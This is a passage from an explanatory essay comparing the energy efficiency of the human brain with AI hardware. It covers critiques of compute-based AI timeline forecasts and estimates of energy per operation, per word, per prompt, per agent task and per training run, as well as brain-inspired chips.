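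Yudkowsky argued that if matching the brain's use of a resource were a good way to predict when AI will arrive, it should work for energy as well as for computation. People see at once that it fails for energy because they know that neurons and transistors use energy very differently. They don't know how the brain uses computation, or how the first human-level AI will, and he thought this ignorance made the comparison based on computation look better than it was. In his review, Alexander gives a similar example of a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon.

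Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered the watts argument in a reply to Yudkowsky that December. He said he would be interested in a forecast based on power if the evidence for power resembled the evidence for computation. AI would have to improve steadily as its power use rose and show insect-like abilities at about the power of an insect's brain, with no better measure available. On this reasoning, the case for counting FLOP rests on how AI has progressed, and the brain only provides a reference point.

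Karnofsky has the stronger argument, because computation has predicted AI's progress and power use has not. His defence claims less for the forecast, though. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, explains why. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when somebody can afford to do it is a soft upper bound on when transformative AI arrives.

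Six years later, the forecast's median looks far too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander attributes most of the error to underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, based largely on one study of image recognition, but they improved by about 200%. Effective computation, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold the forecast implied. Putting the measured rates into a later version of the model moves its forecast to about 2030.

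None of that error came from the brain's power. The two growth rates differ by a factor of three a year, which is enough to cancel the hundredfold effect of Cotra's efficiency adjustment in a little over four years. Alexander also reports that keeping only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's result. Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner, but the new paradigm he thought might bring it had not appeared when Alexander wrote.

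### Is the brain already near the limit?

The power budget also figures in arguments about what happens after AI matches the brain. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argued that the brain is close to the practical limits of energy efficiency, which would leave chips little room to improve once they match its efficiency. If the brain were six orders of magnitude short of those limits, as Yudkowsky had suggested, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after that point, and an AI that designed its own hardware might reach the limits much faster. Cannell excluded reversible computers and other exotic hardware.

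On the figures above, a V100 is 15 to 150 times less efficient than the brain. If the brain is within a factor of ten of the limit on efficiency, chips can become at most 150 to 1,500 times more efficient than the V100. If the brain is a million times below the limit, that maximum rises to 15 million to 150 million times.

Cannell's case depends on treating a synaptic operation as an analogue multiplication, which gets its precision by averaging over many particles. The random error in a count of N particles is about √N, so n bits of precision take about 2²ⁿ particles, or 65,000 for 8 bits. At roughly one electronvolt per particle (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J), the energy needed to make a single step reliable, an 8-bit operation takes about 10⁻¹⁴ J. A 20 W brain performing 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second has 2 × 10⁻¹³ J for each, which is only 20 times as much and must also cover wiring and upkeep.

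The result is very sensitive to the precision. At 5 bits, the same rule requires about 1,000 particles, and the gap grows to more than a thousand.

Cannell also assumed that a wire works like a row of nanometre-sized cells, each of which uses about the energy of erasing a bit to pass the bit to the next. Merkle's figure for an axon, 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ J per millimetre, is equivalent to 1.2 kT per nanometre, so under this assumption axons are about as energy-efficient as wires can be.

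*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil, disputes that these are limits of physics. Moving a bit along a wire doesn't erase it, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for the move. Physics also doesn't require a synapse to get its precision by counting particles.

Merkle's own formula supports the objection about wires. An impulse's energy is proportional to the square of its voltage, and thermal noise on a millimetre of his axon is only about 0.07 mV. A 1 mV signal would be well above that noise and use 12,000 times less energy than the 110 mV he assumed. Neurons can't use so small a signal because ion channels need tens of millivolts to open and close sharply, and ordinary transistors have much the same problem.

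So the brain is probably far from the thermodynamic limit, but Cannell may still be roughly right about machines built from switches like today's. How much further hardware can improve depends on whether engineers can replace those switches, and the 20 W figure doesn't show whether they can.

### The electricity bill

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and the brain, doubts that efficiency matters much here. A machine that used 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kW, which would cost $2 an hour at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. That is well below the minimum wage in rich countries, so the machine's owner would happily pay it if the machine could do a person's work. Even at 10,000 times the brain's power, the electricity would cost $20 an hour, less than many skilled workers earn.

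The chips would probably cost more than the electricity. Twenty kilowatts can power 67 V100s. Christiano guesses that each one costs $3,000 to manufacture, so together they would add about $4.60 an hour over five years.

Power matters more when there are many machines. A million machines drawing 20 kW each would need 20 GW, the output of about 20 large nuclear reactors, and 175 million would use all the electricity the world now generates. An inefficient AI could therefore be cheap enough to replace one worker long before anyone could power enough copies to replace most workers.

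## Is the brain more energy-efficient than today's AI?

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws up to 700 W, enough to power 35 human brains. El Capitan, which topped the world ranking of supercomputers in 2025, draws 29.6 MW, enough for about 1.5 million brains. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to call the brain by far the most energy-efficient computing device known. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) makes the narrower claim that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems.

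Power alone is a poor measure of efficiency because it leaves out how much work gets done each second. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts El Capitan at 5.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule, or 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at full power. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle estimate, El Capitan does as much arithmetic as 1,700 brains. The brain's advantage is then a factor of about 850 in energy per operation, compared with 1.5 million in power.

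Chiel and colleagues concede that the brain's efficiency in FLOP per joule may stay unknown until someone defines a biological equivalent of the FLOP. They also cite a calculation that mimicking the brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. That calculation estimates the energy needed to simulate brain tissue in detail, not to do the brain's tasks.

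### Energy per operation

Physiologists have measured the brain's watts, but nobody has measured its operations per second. In a review of brain-inspired engineering, Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, assumes that neurons fire 0.7 times a second on average and that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. For the lower number of synapses:

0.7 per second × 10¹⁴ synapses ÷ 20 W = 3.5 × 10¹² synaptic operations per joule

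The higher number gives 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, gets 4 × 10¹⁶ by assuming 10¹⁸ operations per second and 25 W. The two estimates assume nearly the same power, but their operations per second differ by a factor of 1,400 to 14,000. Liang's 10¹⁸ operations per second is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range.

Chip efficiency is also uncertain, but much less so. Nvidia's R200, which entered production in 2026, peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule with 4-bit numbers. That figure counts multiplications by zero, which the chip skips. Sharma assumes 10¹² for real AI workloads, which also use energy to move data and for cooling.

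| Assumption about the brain | Operations per joule | Compared with a chip in real use (10¹²) | Compared with the R200's peak (2.5 × 10¹³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olin-Ammentorp, 10¹⁴ synapses | 3.5 × 10¹² | Brain 3.5 times better | Chip 7 times better |
| Olin-Ammentorp, 10¹⁵ synapses | 3.5 × 10¹³ | Brain 35 times better | Brain 1.4 times better |
| Carlsmith, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | Brain 50 times better | Brain 2 times better |
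| Sharma, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁴ | Brain 500 times better | Brain 20 times better |
| Liang, 10¹⁸ operations per second | 4 × 10¹⁶ | Brain 40,000 times better | Brain 1,600 times better |

Olin-Ammentorp compared his estimate of the brain's energy efficiency with the efficiency of 170 AI chips. Most chips were less efficient than even his lower figure for the brain, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers came close to it or passed it. Such low precision is a fair match for a synapse, whose strength carries about 4.7 bits of information by one estimate. But a synapse also changes with use and releases its transmitter partly at random, and nobody knows how many multiplications that is equivalent to.

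### Energy per word

Measuring finished work avoids having to count the brain's operations. Olin-Ammentorp chose words, because people and language models both produce them. People converse at a median of about 200 words a minute:

20 J per second × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 J per word

A slow talker, at 100 words a minute, uses 12 J per word, and a fast one, at 300, uses 4 J. He compared these figures with published measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. The measurements are per token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step, and he assumed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people.

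Those measurements cover only the graphics chips. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured a whole server and found that the graphics chips used only 55% to 59% of its energy. The server used 0.92 J per token when running Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, under heavy chat traffic. That is 1.8 J per word at two tokens per word. Olin-Ammentorp's result therefore still holds when the rest of the server is included, at least for this model on a busy machine.

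The spoken word is a more doubtful choice of unit. People talk at a pace that suits speaking and listening, and careful writing is far slower. The brain of someone who writes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day uses about 580 J per word. On the other hand, the brain also sees, hears and keeps the body upright while a person talks. Olin-Ammentorp includes the energy for these functions because a person can't switch them off. If we count only the extra 1 W or so that mental effort requires, a spoken word takes 0.3 J, and the brain is more efficient than even the busy server. None of these figures accounts for the quality of the words.

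### Why AI needs a crowd

The server also loses its advantage over a talking brain when it has few users. At one chat request per second instead of 16, Luo and colleagues measured 3 J per token, or about 6 J per word, the same as the brain. When the model worked through mathematics problems one at a time, it used 30 J per token, or 60 J per word, ten times as much as the brain.

A language model has to read its parameters from memory to produce each token. At 16 bits each, 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB, while the fast memory beside a chip's arithmetic units holds only tens of megabytes. The chip therefore has to bring the parameters in from slower memory again and again, which takes time and energy. Batching shares this work by using each parameter for many people's requests before fetching the next. Olin-Ammentorp models the effect as:

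energy per token ≈ m + k ÷ b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to load the parameters once, and m is the energy each extra token adds. A request processed alone accounts for all of k, while each request in a batch of 20 accounts for a twentieth of it.

The server in Luo and colleagues' tests drew about 1.4 kW whether it was busy or not, but it produced about 48 tokens per second when solving a single mathematics problem and 1,494 under heavy chat traffic. Companies can't increase the batch size indefinitely, because very large batches make every user wait longer.

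A brain can't answer 20 people at once, but it doesn't need to, because each synapse stores its strength where it acts on the signal. The brain therefore has no separate store of parameters to read from. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes in total, at least 200 times the memory of the largest chip in his survey. Storing parameters where they are used matters most for a robot or private assistant that serves one person, since it has no requests from other users to batch together.

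### Prompts and long tasks

AI companies usually report energy in watt-hours. One watt-hour is 3,600 J, enough to run a brain for three minutes. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh, enough to run a brain for 43 seconds. This figure includes the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines held in reserve, and the data centre's cooling and power conversion, but not training, the outside network or the user's device.

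The median Gemini prompt uses about as much energy as the brain does in 43 seconds, long enough for a person to say about 140 words. Gemini and a person who already knows what to say therefore use roughly the same energy to give a short answer. If the person has to look something up first, Gemini uses less. Google says the median prompt used 33 times as much energy a year earlier, or as much as the brain uses in 24 minutes.

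Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar comparison in February 2026, saying that AI had "probably" caught up with people in the energy needed to answer a question once training is over (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He is probably right about short answers. Altman had earlier given 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, which a 20-watt brain uses in about a minute, but he did not explain how OpenAI measured it.

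Longer tasks give a different result. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of AI's energy use and adjusts them to cover the same parts of the system. The table combines some of its figures with direct measurements. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results as it goes.

| Work done by AI | Energy | Equivalent running time of a 20 W brain |
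|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds |
| Short chat answer (Bahi) | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute |
| Answer from a reasoning model (Bahi) | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent (Bahi) | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours |
| One coding task on a dedicated server (Luo and colleagues) | 830 Wh | 42 hours |
| A day of one developer's coding agents (Bahi) | 2,150 Wh | 4.5 days |

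Bahi calls his agent figures the least certain in the database. They come from two people who multiplied the token counts in their usage logs by estimated energy per token. The 830 Wh figure is a measured average over 50 tasks in which the agent had to fix problems in real software. Most tasks in that benchmark would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, in which the engineer's brain would use under 20 Wh. The agent therefore used more than 40 times as much energy as the engineer's brain would.

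The agent used a lot of energy for several reasons. It worked alone, so the server couldn't batch its requests, and its turns grew longer as it accumulated more text to process. The server also kept drawing power while the agent waited for programs to finish. A commercial service can batch requests from many agents, which may be why Bahi's estimate is lower.

The choice of model matters too. In *AgentStop*, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on a consumer device, using a model that activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Its failed attempts at tasks from the same benchmark used about 3 Wh each, less than a hundredth of what the dedicated server used per task. The brain uses that much energy in about nine minutes, but because these attempts failed, the figure does not show how much energy the agent needs to complete a task.

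The comparison also depends on how much of the person is included. Google's figure covers cooling and idle machines, whose nearest human equivalents are the rest of the body and sleep. At 100 W, the body uses as much energy as the median Gemini prompt in less than nine seconds. A day of coding agents uses slightly less than the 2,400 Wh the body uses in 24 hours.

### The energy of learning

Olin-Ammentorp estimates the energy of human learning from the whole body's 100 W, because the body gathers the experience that the brain learns from. Over 25 years, that comes to 22 MWh, of which the brain uses 4.4 MWh. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 310 GWh, enough to sustain 14,000 people, or 70,000 brains, for 25 years. The Grok figure is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from the previous model.

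Part of this gap comes from the amount of computation AI training uses, rather than the efficiency of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that recent frontier training runs used around 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times Cotra's lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for a brain. If Cotra's figure is roughly right, AI would need about 100 times as much energy as a brain to learn, even on equally efficient hardware.

At a summit in India, Altman replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human," citing 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. A human body running at 100 W uses 17.5 MWh over 20 years, and Grok 4's training took about 18,000 times as much. But a company can train a model once and copy it for millions of users, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

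Suppose a model that took 310 GWh to train answered a billion messages a day for a year, the volume OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in late 2024. Training would add 0.85 Wh to each message. The brain uses that much energy in only two and a half minutes, but it is more than Google's or OpenAI's figure for the energy needed to produce the answer. Training would add more per message for a model with fewer users or one replaced sooner.

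Altman also argued that the human total should include evolution and the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. If they lived for 30 years on average, their brains used about 5 × 10⁸ GWh, more than a million times the energy of Grok 4's training. Including that energy doesn't help AI much, because language models learn from text that those people wrote, so it counts toward both totals.

A more serious difficulty is that people use energy whether or not they are working. If an AI system takes over an accountant's work, the accountant still eats, and the accountant's brain still uses about 20 W. The machine's electricity therefore adds to the world's energy use, even when the machine needs less energy per answer. Comparing efficiencies can show which system uses less energy for a task, but it can't show that handing the task to a machine saves energy.

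### Brain-inspired chips

Chiel and colleagues want engineers to borrow more from the brain, and cite Intel's Loihi 2 chip as one example. Its artificial neurons communicate in brief spikes, as real ones do, so a connection that carries no signal needs little energy. Ordinary AI chips mostly multiply whole tables of numbers, including many entries that contribute little.

Measured energy savings from brain-inspired chips have been much smaller than the million-fold gap in power. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu and colleagues (2025) ran a 370-million-parameter language model using about half the energy of comparable models on a small graphics chip. In *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time*, Modha and colleagues (2023) reported that IBM's NorthPole chip, tested on image recognition, processed 25 times as many images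 per joule as a graphics chip made with similar manufacturing technology.

NorthPole keeps memory next to the arithmetic, as the brain does, but doesn't use spikes. Keeping them close together addresses the problem that makes batching necessary. However, each chip holds only 224 MB, so a 27-billion-parameter model would need at least 60 of them even at 4 bits per parameter. Google achieved a larger saving than either of these gains, 33-fold in a year, without brain-inspired chips, though that figure compares one company's service at two dates rather than two chips on the same task.

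Olin-Ammentorp expects copying the brain to help more with memory and learning than with arithmetic, which chip companies already work hard to improve. A person can take in a new fact and use it at once, and the brain changes only the connections involved. Nobody has found an equally selective and effective way to update a large language model, so a chip that matched the brain's energy per operation would still have to run today's energy-intensive training methods.
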